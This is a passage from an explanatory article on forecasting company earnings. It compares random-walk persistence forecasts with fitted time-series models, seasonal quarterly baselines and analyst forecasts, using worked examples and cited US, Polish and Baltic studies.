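| 0.8 | 10% | 18 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 8 |

Annual earnings provide one observation a year, so the second row corresponds to 38 years of history. With ten years of data, estimation error raises the model's mean squared forecast error by roughly 20%, and the model beats persistence only if f is below about 0.67. Fitting one model to many companies at once reduces the estimation error but requires assuming that the companies behave alike.

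Estimates of f also tend to be too low in short samples. The average of a short sample lies in the middle of the path the earnings happened to take, so earnings seem to return to that average more reliably than they return to the true m. A standard approximation puts the bias at (1 + 3f)/n. If f is 0.9 and there are 40 observations, the average estimate is about 0.81. A forecaster who used 0.81 would expect 19% of any gap to close in a year, when only 10% does. That mistake raises the MSE by about 4% even if the forecaster knows m exactly, so the 5% figure understates the increase in MSE when f is close to one.

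A perfect model of this kind has a larger advantage over persistence further ahead, because earnings have more time to return to normal. For three years ahead, the advantage is (1 − f³)/2, or about 14% when f is 0.9. But errors in m and f also add more to the forecast error at that distance. By the same kind of calculation, the model fitted to 40 observations is only about 2% better than persistence.

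### When it pays to ignore growth

Growth poses the same problem. Suppose that earnings follow a random walk with a true drift of d a year, and that s is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. A forecaster who ignores the drift has an MSE of s² + d². One who estimates it as the average of the last T changes has an MSE of s² + s²/T, because an average of T changes has a variance of s²/T. Ignoring the drift is therefore better whenever:

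|d| < s/√T

If s is $0.20 and the forecaster has 20 past changes, the threshold is about $0.045. For a company whose EPS grows by four cents a year, a forecast of no growth is therefore still more accurate on average. The forecaster would need 100 years of data to detect growth of two cents a year well enough to benefit from it.

The threshold is the same at every horizon because both errors grow in proportion to the number of years ahead. But the penalty for ignoring a large drift grows with the horizon. If s is $0.20 and the drift is $0.10, ignoring the drift raises the MSE by 25% for a forecast one year ahead and doubles it for a forecast four years ahead.

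One way to avoid this problem is to estimate the drift from something other than the company's own history. Lacina, Lee and Xu (2012), in *An Evaluation of Financial Analysts and Naïve Methods in Forecasting Long-Term Earnings*, used two naive forecasts, a plain random walk and one that grows with the economy. The second will be wrong for companies that grow much faster or slower than the economy, but it avoids the noise of a company-by-company average.

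### Why earnings behave this way

Many events that change a company's profit have lasting effects. A company that opens 50 stores or loses its largest customer will usually see the effect in next year's profit as well as this year's. The last reported figure already reflects such changes, while an average of the past ten years gives them little weight.

Economists expect competition to bring profitability slowly back towards normal, because high profits attract rivals and companies leave businesses with low profits. In *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, Fama and French (2000) estimated that the gap from normal closes by about 38% a year. In the model above, that corresponds to an f of 0.62 and a potential gain of 19%, which looks like a serious weakness in persistence.

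However, profitability is profit relative to the capital used to earn it, so EPS can hold steady while profitability falls if the company reinvests its profit. Suppose a company has $10.00 of shareholders' equity per share and earns $2.00, a return of 20%, when the normal return is 12%. If 38% of the gap closes, the return falls to about 17%. But if the company kept all of last year's profit, its equity is now $12.00 a share and it earns about $2.04. If it paid out half as dividends, its equity is $11.00 a share and it earns about $1.87, so EPS falls by a smaller percentage than the return does.

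The most obvious alternative to persistence is to assume that a company's rapid earnings growth will continue. Competition also makes this forecast less accurate, because other companies can see from the growth where the profits are and compete for them.

Managers have some control over when costs and revenues appear in the accounts, and they have a reason to report steady profits. *Income-Smoothing Behavior Under Selected Stochastic Processes* (1972) quotes an earlier argument that owners and creditors have more confidence in managers who report stable earnings. Smoothing makes the persistence forecast more accurate, but not always harder to beat. If managers smooth away a temporary windfall, other forecasters can't beat persistence by predicting the windfall's reversal. If managers spread a lasting gain of $0.40 over two years, persistence misses by $0.20 twice instead of $0.40 once, which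 halves its total squared error. But a forecaster who has noticed the habit can predict the second rise from the first.

Businesses also change, which can make a model fitted to past earnings forecast badly. Kantsyrev (2005), in *Does Adaptive EPS Forecasting Make Analysts' Forecasts Redundant?*, argues that a formula that describes a company's earnings well in one period may be wrong in the next because of the business cycle, new technology or shifts in its industry. He therefore chose a new model for each company every time another year's earnings arrived, instead of only updating the old model's coefficients.

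Persistence has no coefficients to go out of date. Suppose a company with normal EPS of $3.00 sells half its business and then earns $1.50. A model with m = $3.00 and f = 0.6 forecasts a recovery to $2.10, even though the lost profit now belongs to the buyer. Persistence forecasts $1.50. The forecaster could re-estimate the model using only the years since the sale, but there would be almost no data.

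This makes the shortage of data worse than the break-even table shows. A longer record has more observations, but the oldest ones may describe a company that has since changed. Bradshaw and colleagues note that the more elaborate models in the early research needed 10 to 20 years of earnings. Testing only companies with records that long also leaves out many that failed or disappeared in a takeover.

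### The evidence on annual earnings

The first well-known evidence came from Ian Little, an Oxford economist, in 1962. He thought it was "useless to try to predict the future earnings of a company" from any single measure of its past earnings growth, or from its dividends or size, according to a newspaper report quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Finance and Industry*. He returned to the subject in *Higgledy piggledy growth again* (Rayner and Little, 1966), a study of the earnings and dividends of UK companies from 1951 to 1961.

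Little's claim about growth also matters for persistence. If past growth doesn't predict future growth, earnings have no momentum that a rival forecast could use. Earnings also can't tend strongly to return to normal, because unusually fast growth would then tend to be followed by slow growth.

Ball and Watts (1972) studied the statistical process behind annual earnings and found that it was close to a simple random walk. But individual companies could still have followed different patterns. If earnings had momentum at some companies and tended to reverse at others, these patterns could cancel out in an average across companies, and a model fitted to each company separately might still beat persistence.

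Two studies in 1977 compared the random walk with more complex models, one by Albrecht, Lookabill and McKeown and the other by Watts and Leftwich, in *Time-Series of Annual Accounting Earnings*. Both used the Box-Jenkins method, in which the researcher examines how a series relates to its own past values, uses this to pick a formula from a large family, and estimates its coefficients. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the random walk did at least as well as these models in both studies. Watts and Leftwich concluded that it was still a good description of annual earnings, even for individual companies.

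The long-lived companies in these tests should have suited the fitted models, because they supplied more data than usual and had probably changed less than younger businesses. The models still did not beat the persistence forecast, which is fairly strong evidence in its favor. The evidence is weaker for young companies. Their short records make estimation even harder, but their earnings may also contain more growth and more losses.

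In a 1993 review, Lawrence Brown wrote that the question of whether annual earnings follow a random walk had been "pretty much resolved by the late 1970s". Later work has mostly supported him. Bradshaw and colleagues found that the plain random walk was more accurate than more complicated time-series models, including a random walk with drift. In *Financial Statement Analysis and Earnings Forecasting*, a 2018 review of forecasting methods, Monahan concluded that the random walk tends to be as accurate as the alternatives and sometimes more accurate.

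Brown's conclusion applies only to annual earnings. Quarterly earnings often have a seasonal pattern, and Bradshaw and colleagues note that elaborate models have consistently forecast them more accurately than a simple random walk.

### What the evidence does not prove

The early studies show that the random walk is a good approximation for forecasting annual earnings, but they do not prove that earnings follow one. If the true f is 0.9, an estimate from 40 years of data has a standard error of about 0.07, and the bias described above adds to the uncertainty. True values of 0.9 and 1 would therefore often produce similar estimates. They would also produce almost the same forecasting results, since a fitted model gains next to nothing over the random walk in either case.

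Monahan finds the random walk's success puzzling because it conflicts with standard economic assumptions, accounting practice, and how people teach and do financial analysis. If earnings were a random walk, competition would never erode an unusually high profit. He also argues that models based only on a company's past earnings are poorly suited to forecasting. On this view, the random walk has outperformed other weak models, which does not make it the best way to forecast earnings.

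A forecaster can also use information from outside the earnings record. *It's Not Higgledy-Piggledy Growth!* (1992), a reply to the research that Little began, used the ratio of earnings to share price as a measure of the growth that investors expected. Companies with low ratios, whose shares were expensive relative to their earnings, went on to have significantly faster earnings growth than average, while those with high ratios had slower growth. Part of this may come from temporary dips in profit, which lower the ratio in one year and make growth look rapid when earnings recover in the next. Still, the result shows that changes in earnings can be predictable even when past growth is little help in predicting them.

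A forecast can also be hard to beat and still be inaccurate. If a company's EPS is $1.00 and follows a random walk with yearly changes of about $0.30, nobody who relies on past earnings can do better than persistence, yet its typical error is about 30%. In Fried and Givoly's 1982 study, the random walk missed annual EPS by an average of 20.3%. If EPS instead rises from $2.00 by exactly five cents every year, persistence misses by less than 2.5%, which most investors would consider excellent, but it is easy to beat because adding five cents to the last reported figure predicts EPS exactly.

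### Where persistence is weak

One of the persistence forecast's clearest weaknesses is that it ignores steady growth. Suppose a water utility's EPS grows by an average of $0.05 a year, and its yearly changes have a standard deviation of only $0.02. Estimating growth from even one past change is then more accurate than assuming no growth. Adding the average of five past changes to the last reported figure cuts the RMSE from about 5.4 cents to 2.2 cents.

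Few companies grow that smoothly, and the evidence on drift is mixed. Fried and Givoly found that adding each company's past growth reduced the average error slightly, from 20.3% to 19.3%. Bradshaw and colleagues, using a much broader sample, found that drift made the forecasts worse. In 1977, Albrecht and colleagues found that drift helped for plain earnings but not for earnings divided by shareholders' equity, which fits the example of reinvested profit above. Equity grows as the company retains its earnings, so dividing by it probably removes much of the growth that drift would otherwise capture.

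Persistence also does worse when profits are extreme. Its expected squared error in a given year is s² + (1 − f)²(x(t) − m)², which rises with the square of profit's distance from its normal level, m. The (1 − f)/2 gain is an average over all years, and most of it comes from years when profits are unusually high or low.

| Distance of last year's earnings from normal | Perfect model's cut in MSE, f = 0.9 | Perfect model's cut in MSE, f = 0.6 |
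|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 1% | 6% |
| One standard deviation | 5% | 20% |
| Two standard deviations | 17% | 50% |

The table is based on the assumption that the same fraction of the gap closes every year, however wide the gap is. Fama and French found that profitability returns to the mean faster when it is far away in either direction, and faster from below than from above. The persistence forecast should therefore be even less accurate at the extremes than the table implies, especially after very poor results. A forecaster could reasonably use the persistence forecast unchanged for most companies and adjust it only for the outliers.

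Each one-off item adds to the error of the persistence forecast twice. If a company pays $0.30 a share to settle a lawsuit, the forecast leaves out the charge in the year it happens and wrongly includes it the year after. Suppose the lasting part of earnings changes with variance s² and one-off items have variance v. A forecaster who could identify and remove every past one-off would have an MSE of s² + v, since the next one would still be a surprise, while persistence would have an MSE of s² + 2v. If v equals s², removing past one-offs cuts the MSE by a third.

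Street earnings already leave out many items that are unlikely to recur, so a persistence forecast built from them benefits from someone else's judgement about what to exclude, while one built from GAAP earnings does not. Even the "naive" forecast tested by Bradshaw and colleagues started from a figure that left out many of these items.

The best-documented weakness of using the last reported figure as a forecast is that losses tend to be less persistent than profits. Lawrence, Sloan and Sun (2014), in a draft of *Why Are Losses Less Persistent Than Profits?*, trace this finding back to Brooks and Buckmaster in 1976. One explanation they give, from Carla Hayn's 1995 study, is that owners can close a business, or the part of it that loses money, so a loss is a weaker guide to future earnings than a profit. Hayn also found that share prices behave as if investors expect losses to be temporary.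 Lawrence and colleagues open with the example of RadioShack, an electronics retailer that announced a wider quarterly loss in March 2014 and said it expected to close up to 1,100 US stores, about a fifth of the total.

The second explanation, from Basu in 1997, is that accounting rules lead companies to record bad news sooner than good news. If a factory will be less profitable for the next ten years, the company may have to write down its value at once, which puts many years of bad news into one year's earnings. If the factory will be more profitable, the gain appears gradually as the company earns it. Large losses therefore often contain charges that will not recur, while good news tends to stay in earnings for years.

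The two explanations call for different corrections. Suppose a company loses $1.00 a share, including a write-down of $0.70. A forecaster can find the write-down in the accounts and start from a loss of $0.30 instead. But the forecaster can't tell from the earnings record whether the company will also close its worst stores, and its managers may not have decided yet.

Some losses last, so forecasting that every loss will disappear would also be a crude rule. *Valuing Loss Firms* shows that a simple model can help predict whether a loss-making company will return to profit within a year, and uses the estimated probabilities to separate temporary losses from persistent ones. Even well-informed forecasters struggle with loss-making companies. *Post Loss/Profit Announcement Drift* cites earlier research in which the most recent analyst forecast missed earnings by substantially more at these companies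 than at profitable ones. Persistence is easier to beat after a loss, but the forecast that beats it may still have a large error.

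## Is last quarter or the same quarter a year ago the stronger baseline?

The obvious baseline for annual earnings is the previous year's figure. For quarterly earnings, the baseline can be either last quarter's figure, which is more recent, or the figure from the same quarter a year earlier, which matches the season. Which is stronger depends on whether a company's earnings change more from one quarter to the next or from one year to the next.

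In the formulas below, t is the quarter being forecast, Q(t−1) is the quarter just reported, and Q(t−4) is the quarter one year before t.

### A rule for choosing

Suppose that quarterly earnings are stable, with no growth and a constant variance V. Their autocorrelation at lag k, written r(k), is the correlation between earnings in one quarter and earnings k quarters earlier. Carrying forward the figure from k quarters ago gives a mean squared error of:

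average of [Q(t) − Q(t−k)]² = V + V − 2r(k)V = 2V(1 − r(k))

A persistence forecast has a smaller error when the autocorrelation at its lag is higher. Last-quarter persistence therefore has the lower MSE if r(1), the correlation between earnings one quarter apart, is greater than r(4), the correlation between earnings four quarters apart. If r(4) is greater, same-quarter persistence does better. A toy shop's earnings are seasonal, so its r(4) is close to one and its r(1) is low or negative. At a company without seasonal earnings, the correlation normally falls as the lag grows, so r(1) is greater.

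Even a modest seasonal pattern can make the same quarter a year ago the stronger baseline. Suppose a company's earnings are the sum of a fixed seasonal pattern and a nonseasonal part, which has a standard deviation of $0.10 and autocorrelations of 0.7 at lag one and 0.24 at lag four. The seasonal pattern cancels out of the same-quarter forecast's error, leaving an MSE of 2 × 0.01 × 0.76, or 0.0152. Last-quarter persistence has an MSE of 0.006 plus the average squared seasonal change from one quarter to the next. Same-quarter persistence therefore has the lower MSE when the typical seasonal change is more than about ten cents.

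Earnings growth favors last quarter as the baseline. If earnings rise by d every quarter, the last-quarter forecast misses one quarter of growth and the same-quarter forecast misses four, which adds d² to the first forecast's mean squared error and 16d² to the second's. Adding drift removes this disadvantage if the forecaster can estimate the drift well.

The stronger baseline also depends on the forecast horizon. For a forecast h quarters ahead, the latest reported quarter is h quarters before the target, so the comparison is between r(h) and r(4). Four quarters ahead, both baselines use the same figure.

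### Three models that use both quarters

The retailer earned $0.10 a share more in its holiday quarter than in the same quarter a year earlier. That suggests the next quarter will also improve on last year, but same-quarter persistence doesn't use this information. Three models from the 1970s start with earnings from the same quarter a year ago and adjust for more recent results. All three are ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving-average) models, the family of formulas from which forecasters select one using the Box-Jenkins method.

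Foster's 1977 model is the simplest:

F(t) = Q(t−4) + f(Q(t−1) − Q(t−5)) + d

The model starts from earnings in the same quarter last year and adds a fraction f of the latest quarter's change from a year earlier, plus a constant d. With f = 0.4 and d = 0, the retailer's forecast is 0.44 + 0.4 × (1.30 − 1.20), or 0.48, a cent below the actual 0.49. If f and d are both zero, the model is same-quarter persistence.

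The constant is smaller than the drift in a persistence forecast because the f term already includes some of the usual growth. If earnings grow by m a year on average, then m = fm + d, so d = (1 − f)m. For the retailer, d is 0.6 × 0.06, or about 0.04. Adding it raises the forecast to 0.52, which is slightly less accurate in this case.

Watts in 1975 and Griffin in 1977 arrived at a longer formula:

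F(t) = Q(t−4) + (Q(t−1) − Q(t−5)) − g·a(t−1) − h·a(t−4) + g·h·a(t−5)

Here a(s) is the model's error in quarter s, actual minus forecast, and g and h are fractions. The model adds all of the latest yearly change, then subtracts part of last quarter's surprise and part of the surprise in the same quarter a year ago, because surprises are often partly temporary. The last term adjusts for the overlap between the two corrections. Before any correction, the retailer's forecast is 0.44 + 0.10, or 0.54. If the model underestimated the holiday quarter by 0.06 and g is 0.5, correcting for that error lowers the forecast to 0.51.

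Brown and Rozeff (1979), in *Univariate Time-Series Models of Quarterly Accounting Earnings per Share*, kept Foster's formula but replaced the constant with a correction for the year-old surprise:

F(t) = Q(t−4) + f(Q(t−1) − Q(t−5)) − h·a(t−4)

If the retailer's first quarter of year two contained an unexpected one-off gain of 0.04, Foster's model would carry the whole gain into the next forecast. With h = 0.5, the Brown-Rozeff model would subtract 0.02 and forecast 0.46. According to Grigaliūnienė, Foster acknowledged that his model left out a seasonal effect of this kind.

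These researchers looked for one formula that would suit companies in general, then estimated its coefficients separately for each company. In Foster's sample of 69 companies, the common formula forecast the next quarter better than formulas chosen for each company. This fits the earlier calculations of the error that estimation adds, since choosing a formula from a short record is another source of error. But a common formula that starts from Q(t−4) assumes that every company's earnings are seasonal.

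### The pattern in yearly changes

The models use a regular pattern in year-on-year changes. A company whose earnings rise year on year in one quarter tends to report smaller and smaller year-on-year gains over the next three quarters, followed by a year-on-year decline in the quarter after that.

Ball and Bartov (1996), in *How naive is the stock market's use of earnings information?*, measured the pattern in 70,728 earnings announcements by US companies from 1974 to 1986. They adjusted each quarter's change in earnings from a year earlier for the company's drift and volatility, ranked the results into ten groups, and used a company's previous four ranks to predict its current one. The coefficients were 0.44, 0.13, 0.05 and −0.22 for the ranks one, two, three and four quarters back. The signs were the same for small, medium and large companies, and the reversal after four quarters was strongest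 for small ones.

The previous four ranks explained about 29% of the variation in the current rank. If the same share of the variation in dollar changes were predictable, a model could cut the MSE of same-quarter persistence with drift by 29%, and its RMSE by about 16%. These figures are a rough guide, because ranks remove the extreme changes that dominate squared errors, and Ball and Bartov measured the fit on the same data they used to estimate the coefficients.

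A mixture of lasting and temporary changes in earnings is enough to produce the pattern. If a retailer opens new stores in April, its earnings are higher than a year earlier for the next four quarters, after which the year-earlier figures also include the new stores. A one-off gain raises the year-over-year change for that quarter and lowers the change for the same quarter a year later by the same amount.

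Suppose each quarter brings a lasting change in earnings with variance s² and a one-off item with variance v. A yearly change contains four lasting changes plus this quarter's one-off item minus last year's, so its variance is 4s² + 2v. Yearly changes one, two and three quarters apart share three, two and one lasting changes, respectively. Those four quarters apart share only a one-off item, with opposite signs. If v is twice s², the correlations between yearly changes one to four quarters apart are 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 and −0.25.

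Jacob, Lys and Sabino (2000), in *Autocorrelation structure of forecast errors from time-series models*, offer a less flattering explanation, which is that researchers may create the pattern themselves by subtracting last year's figure from a series that was already stable. For a stable series, the correlation between yearly changes four quarters apart is:

[2r(4) − 1 − r(8)] / [2(1 − r(4))]

If a company's earnings vary at random around a fixed average, r(4) and r(8) are zero and this correlation is −0.5, even though the earnings are not seasonal. Positive autocorrelation between neighboring quarters produces the positive correlations at shorter lags. Jacob and colleagues sorted companies by whether their earnings behaved like a seasonal random walk and found the full pattern only among companies whose earnings did not.

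Another data set provides a check on this. *Modeling of Nonseasonal Quarterly Earnings Data* (Bathke, Lorek and Willinger, 2005) reports average autocorrelations of earnings and of yearly changes in earnings for 296 US companies without a detectable seasonal pattern. The first row below comes from applying the formula, and its equivalents for the other lags, to the autocorrelations of earnings.

| Correlation between yearly changes | One quarter apart | Two | Three | Four |
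|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the earnings | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.43 |
| Measured directly | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 | −0.33 |

The match is close at the first three lags and rougher at the fourth, so most of the pattern at these companies seems to come from subtracting the year-ago quarter. The pattern is still useful to a forecaster because it means the errors of same-quarter persistence are partly predictable. But for a company without seasonal earnings, it makes more sense to start from last quarter than to start from the year-ago quarter and correct the result.

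### How far the models beat persistence

Grigaliūnienė collects average percentage errors for one-quarter-ahead forecasts from three US studies: Foster (1977), Bathke and Lorek (1984), and Lorek and Willinger (2005). In *The Contextual Nature of the Predictive Power of Statistically-Based Quarterly Earnings Model*, Lorek and Willinger tested forecasts for the 12 quarters from 2000 to 2002.

| Forecast | 1977 study | 1984 study | 2000–2002 test |
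|---|---|---|---|
| Last-quarter persistence | 34.6% | | |
| Last-quarter persistence with drift | 34.6% | 42.1% | 55.5% |
| Same-quarter persistence | 28.7% | | |
| Same-quarter persistence with drift | 28.3% | 40.4% | 59.4% |
| Foster | 25.8% | 39.8% | 57.6% |
| Watts-Griffin | | 39.7% | 56.2% |
| Brown-Rozeff | | 36.9% | 56.3% |

In the 1977 study, Foster's model had an error 25% smaller than that of last-quarter persistence but only 10% smaller than that of same-quarter persistence. Two-thirds of its improvement over last-quarter persistence therefore came from using the same quarter a year earlier as the starting point. Bradshaw and colleagues remark that elaborate quarterly models consistently beat a simple random walk, which is a weak benchmark for a seasonal company.

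Foster's results also depend on how he scored the forecasts. When he ranked six forecasts from best to worst for each company and quarter, the two versions of persistence without drift tied, with an average rank of 3.85 each. Last-quarter persistence seems to have done about as well in ordinary cases but to have made larger errors when it missed, as it would at a company with one dominant quarter. Similarly, in the 1984 study, last-quarter persistence with drift had a higher average error than the same-quarter version but a better average rank.

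By 2000–2002, last-quarter persistence with drift had overtaken the classic models and had the lowest average error of the five, although the Watts-Griffin model had a slightly better average rank. Same-quarter persistence with drift had the highest average error. The Brown-Rozeff model, which had beaten last-quarter persistence with drift by 12% in 1984, was now slightly behind it.

The ranking also varied by type of company. Lorek and Willinger found that last-quarter persistence with drift was the most accurate for 202 high-technology companies, while the Watts-Griffin model was the most accurate for 218 regulated companies. For the other 796 companies, those two forecasts were jointly the most accurate. Among the regulated companies, the Brown-Rozeff model did best for the 87 utilities, where demand for heating and cooling is seasonal, and last-quarter persistence with drift did best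 for the 131 financial institutions.

The test covered only three years, including a recession, which could favor last quarter's figure because a year-old profit may come from before the downturn. Lorek and Willinger also found more quarterly losses in the test years than in the ten years before. But the recession is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the longer test by Bathke and colleagues, last-quarter persistence had the lowest error in all but two of the ten years, 2001 and 2002.

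Lorek (2014) reviews research on quarterly accounting figures in *A critical assessment of the time-series literature in accounting* and doubts that the classic models still describe databases full of technology, financial and regulated companies. Researchers developed those models using fairly small samples dominated by "old economy" firms. The same doubt applies to same-quarter persistence, because its reputation as the better naive forecast for quarterly earnings comes from the same samples.

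### Companies without seasons

Bathke and colleagues tested that doubt on 831 US companies with complete quarterly earnings from 1984 to 2003, using the first ten years to decide which companies were seasonal. For each company, they calculated the autocorrelation of quarter-to-quarter changes at lags of 4, 8 and 12 quarters, where a yearly pattern would show up. They called a company nonseasonal if all three autocorrelations were less than one standard deviation above zero, which was true of 296 companies (35.6%).

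This filter is crude. A company with no seasonal pattern has only about an 84% chance of passing at each lag, and so about a 60% chance of passing all three if the estimates are independent. The filter probably labels some nonseasonal companies seasonal, and it will also pass some companies with a weak seasonal pattern.

They then made 11,840 one-quarter-ahead forecasts for the nonseasonal companies from 1994 to 2003, updating the models' coefficients each quarter. One of the models was a first-order autoregression, which forecasts a partial return from the latest quarter to the company's average. Earlier researchers had treated it as the standard model for such companies. Two others adjusted the latest quarter for recent forecast errors. The median percentage errors were:

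| Forecast | All quarters | First quarters only |
|---|---|---|
| Last-quarter persistence | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| Moving-average model of quarterly changes | 38.0% | 38.8% |
| The same with an autoregressive term | 39.6% | 40.6% |
| Brown-Rozeff | 42.0% | 38.1% |
| First-order autoregression | 47.8% | 48.0% |

Last-quarter persistence performed best overall, and the autoregression was the worst of the five in all ten years. The study did not test same-quarter persistence, but the autocorrelations of these companies' earnings, 0.27 at lag one and 0.15 at lag four, favor last-quarter persistence. By the rule above, its MSE should be about 14% lower than that of same-quarter persistence.

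The same autocorrelations also make it puzzling that the autoregression didn't beat persistence. For a stable company, forecasting the long-run average every time gives an MSE of V, so a carried-forward figure is more accurate only if its autocorrelation is above 0.5. At 0.27, the average should have been much more accurate than persistence, and the autoregression, which leans toward the average, should have been more accurate too. Most likely, earnings were not stable, and averages over years going back to 1984 were out of date. The median percentage error also gives less weight to the largest misses than the MSE does.

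Lorek, Willinger and Bathke (2008) gave three reasons for the result in *Statistically based quarterly earnings expectation models for nonseasonal firms*, the published version of the study. Last-quarter persistence is simple, the autocorrelations were weaker than in earlier data, and nonseasonal companies lost money more often than seasonal ones. Nonseasonal companies had losses in an average of 6.7 of the 40 quarters from 1984 to 1993, compared with 4.8 for seasonal companies.

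The exception was the first quarter, when last-quarter persistence ranked behind three of the four models even for companies without a seasonal pattern. The first-quarter forecast repeats fourth-quarter earnings, which include corrections to estimates companies used in their accounts earlier in the year. Bathke and colleagues suggest that these corrections make the fourth quarter a poor guide to the next one.

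Last-quarter persistence was also more accurate for larger companies. Its median error was 22.5% for the largest third of the nonseasonal companies and about 40% for the other two-thirds. It was less accurate where investors had fewer other forecasts to use. I/B/E/S had no analyst forecasts for 129 of the 296 companies at the end of 1993, and the median error was 39.2% for these companies and 30.2% for the rest.

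A related test by the same researchers makes the case for last-quarter persistence look weaker. Bathke, Lorek and Willinger (2006), in *Long-Term Earnings Forecast Models for Nonseasonal Firms*, forecast annual earnings one to five years ahead for 167 nonseasonal companies. An autoregression on quarterly figures had an average error of 59.8%, against 62.8% for last-quarter persistence with drift, though the differences among the six forecasts tested were not statistically significant. At these longer horizons, where earnings have more time to return to normal, the autoregression did not repeat its poor performance.

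The 2006 study also suggests that quarterly data help mainly because they contain seasonal information. It cites evidence that adding up forecasts from quarterly models predicts next year's earnings 15–21% more accurately than an annual model does, but it found no such gain for the nonseasonal companies in its own sample.

### Has seasonality weakened?

The share of companies that researchers classified as nonseasonal rose from 12% in a 1984 study to 17% in 2000, 28% in 2006 and 36% in 2008, according to Lorek and colleagues. One possible reason is diversification. Bathke and colleagues' 2006 study gives the example of a toy manufacturer adding products that sell in spring to offset its winter peak. The wave of mergers in the 1980s could have had the same effect on many companies.

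However, these percentages come from different samples. The 2006 study classified companies on 56 quarters of data and the 2008 study on 40. A shorter record gives less precise autocorrelations, which raises the filter's limit of one standard deviation and makes it easier to pass. At lag four, the limit was about 0.16 in the 2006 study and 0.19 in the 2008 study. The higher limit may explain some of the rise from 28% to 36%.

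These figures are also old. Even the 36% is based on data from 1984 to 1993, and the sample was limited to companies that kept reporting until 2003. It shows that a large minority of US companies lacked a clear seasonal pattern then, but not how large that minority is today.

### Evidence from Poland and the Baltic states

In Poland, same-quarter persistence was more accurate than ARIMA models and other random-walk forecasts when Kuryłek first compared them. Kuryłek (2023), in *Can exponential smoothing do better than seasonal random walk*, then tested exponential smoothing, which forecasts from an average of past values that gives recent ones more weight. Same-quarter persistence beat three versions of it, including one that accounts for both trend and seasonality and had done well in US studies.

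In *Can we profit from BigTechs' time series models in predicting earnings*, Kuryłek (2024) used the same 267 companies to test four models from technology firms. Prophet and SilverKite split a series into a trend and a seasonal pattern, while DeepAR and the Temporal Fusion Transformer are neural networks. The scores below are MAAPE, the arctangent measure of percentage error, and lower is better.

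| Forecast | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-quarter persistence | 0.686 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| DeepAR (Amazon) | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.754 |
| SilverKite (LinkedIn) | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| Prophet (Facebook) | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer (Google) | 0.836 | 0.870 | 0.847 |

Same-quarter persistence had the best score in all three years, by a statistically significant margin. For 2019 it also had the lowest MAE and RMSE, though its lead over DeepAR on these measures was not statistically significant. It was still inaccurate in absolute terms, since a forecast that missed by 82% every time would get the same score of 0.687.

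Kuryłek attributes the result to overfitting, in which a model learns patterns in its training data that do not recur. This is plausible because each model was trained on one company at a time, and the neural networks had only 28 training observations per company. The test is therefore weak evidence about what such networks could learn from thousands of companies at once. In the 2023 paper, Kuryłek also suggests that the Polish market behaves more simply than the US market and that EPS there has no trend, in which case a model that estimates a trend only adds noise.

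These results are less informative about which baseline is stronger. In the 2023 and 2024 tests, the forecasts for 2019 used data only up to the end of 2018. If the ARIMA study used the same design, last-quarter persistence would have used earnings from the fourth quarter of 2018 as the forecast for every quarter of 2019. It would have had the full benefit of more recent data only in the first quarter, which was also the quarter in which it did worst in the US data.

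Last quarter was the stronger baseline in the Baltic states during the financial crisis. Grigaliūnienė forecast the earnings of 40 companies there from the fourth quarter of 2008 to the third quarter of 2009. The average percentage error of last-quarter persistence was 21% lower than that of same-quarter persistence. In the third quarter, its error was less than half that of same-quarter persistence, probably because the year-old figures came from before the worst of the slump. Same-quarter persistence did better in the first quarter. The Brown-Rozeff model had the best average rank, even though its average error was higher than that of either baseline.

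Kuryłek's data run from 2010 to 2019, a period chosen to fall between the financial crisis and the pandemic. The two sets of results would be consistent if earnings from the same quarter a year earlier predict well in calm years and poorly when profits are changing quickly, but data on forty companies in one crisis year are not enough to establish that.

### Which version to use

For a fair test, the researcher should choose the baseline separately for each company, using data that were public before the test began. The simplest method is to compare the average size of past quarter-to-quarter changes with that of past year-on-year changes, and use the baseline with the smaller average. For the retailer, these averages are $0.37 and $0.06, so the same quarter a year ago is the stronger baseline. If the test uses squared errors, the researcher should compare the average squared changes instead.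 Unlike the rule based on autocorrelations, this method works even if earnings are not stable.

Five years of data give only 19 quarter-to-quarter changes and 16 year-on-year changes, and a single large write-down can distort both averages. Chang, Hartzmark and colleagues use a measure of seasonality that is less sensitive to extreme values. They rank a company's last 20 quarterly results from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest), then average the five ranks from the same quarter of the year as the coming one. A company whose five best results all came in the holiday quarter gets an average of 18 for that quarter, while one with no seasonal pattern should average about 10.5.

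If a company's record is too short to compare the two baselines, its industry is a reasonable guide. Same-quarter persistence suits retailers and utilities, and last-quarter persistence suits most technology companies and financial institutions. Last-quarter persistence did badly in first quarters even at nonseasonal companies, so a test should show first-quarter errors separately.

The researcher should not choose the more accurate version for each company after seeing the results, because no forecaster could have known in advance which it would be. But publishing the errors of both versions for the whole sample is useful. If a model beats last-quarter persistence by 25% and same-quarter persistence by 2%, nearly all of its apparent skill comes from accounting for seasonality.

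## Are analysts more accurate than the persistence forecast?

For earnings due within about a year, analysts are usually more accurate than persistence. Their lead shrinks as the horizon grows, and in the largest US test of annual EPS it disappeared at just under two years. The lead also depends on the age of the EPS figure used as the persistence forecast. Many tests compare a recent analyst forecast with an EPS figure that is nearly a year old, which favors the analysts.

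It would be odd if analysts did much worse than persistence, because they can copy last year's EPS. The accounting researcher Katherine Schipper wrote in 1991 that only "a surprising degree of incompetence or an exotically perverse objective function" could leave analysts unable to match models of past earnings. Pagach, Chaney and Branson quote the remark in *A Note On Earnings Forecast Source Superiority*, where a statistical model beat the analyst more than a third of the time. One possible reason besides incompetence is that analysts have aims other than accuracy, such as staying on good terms with the managers who talk to them.

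### Where the analysts' lead comes from

Brown, Hagerman and colleagues, in *Security Analyst Superiority Relative to Univariate Time-Series Models in Forecasting Quarterly Earnings* (1987, reposted online in 2014), traced analysts' lead over time-series models to two sources. Analysts have a contemporaneous advantage if they make better use of the information available when the statistical forecast can first be made. They also have a timing advantage if they publish later.

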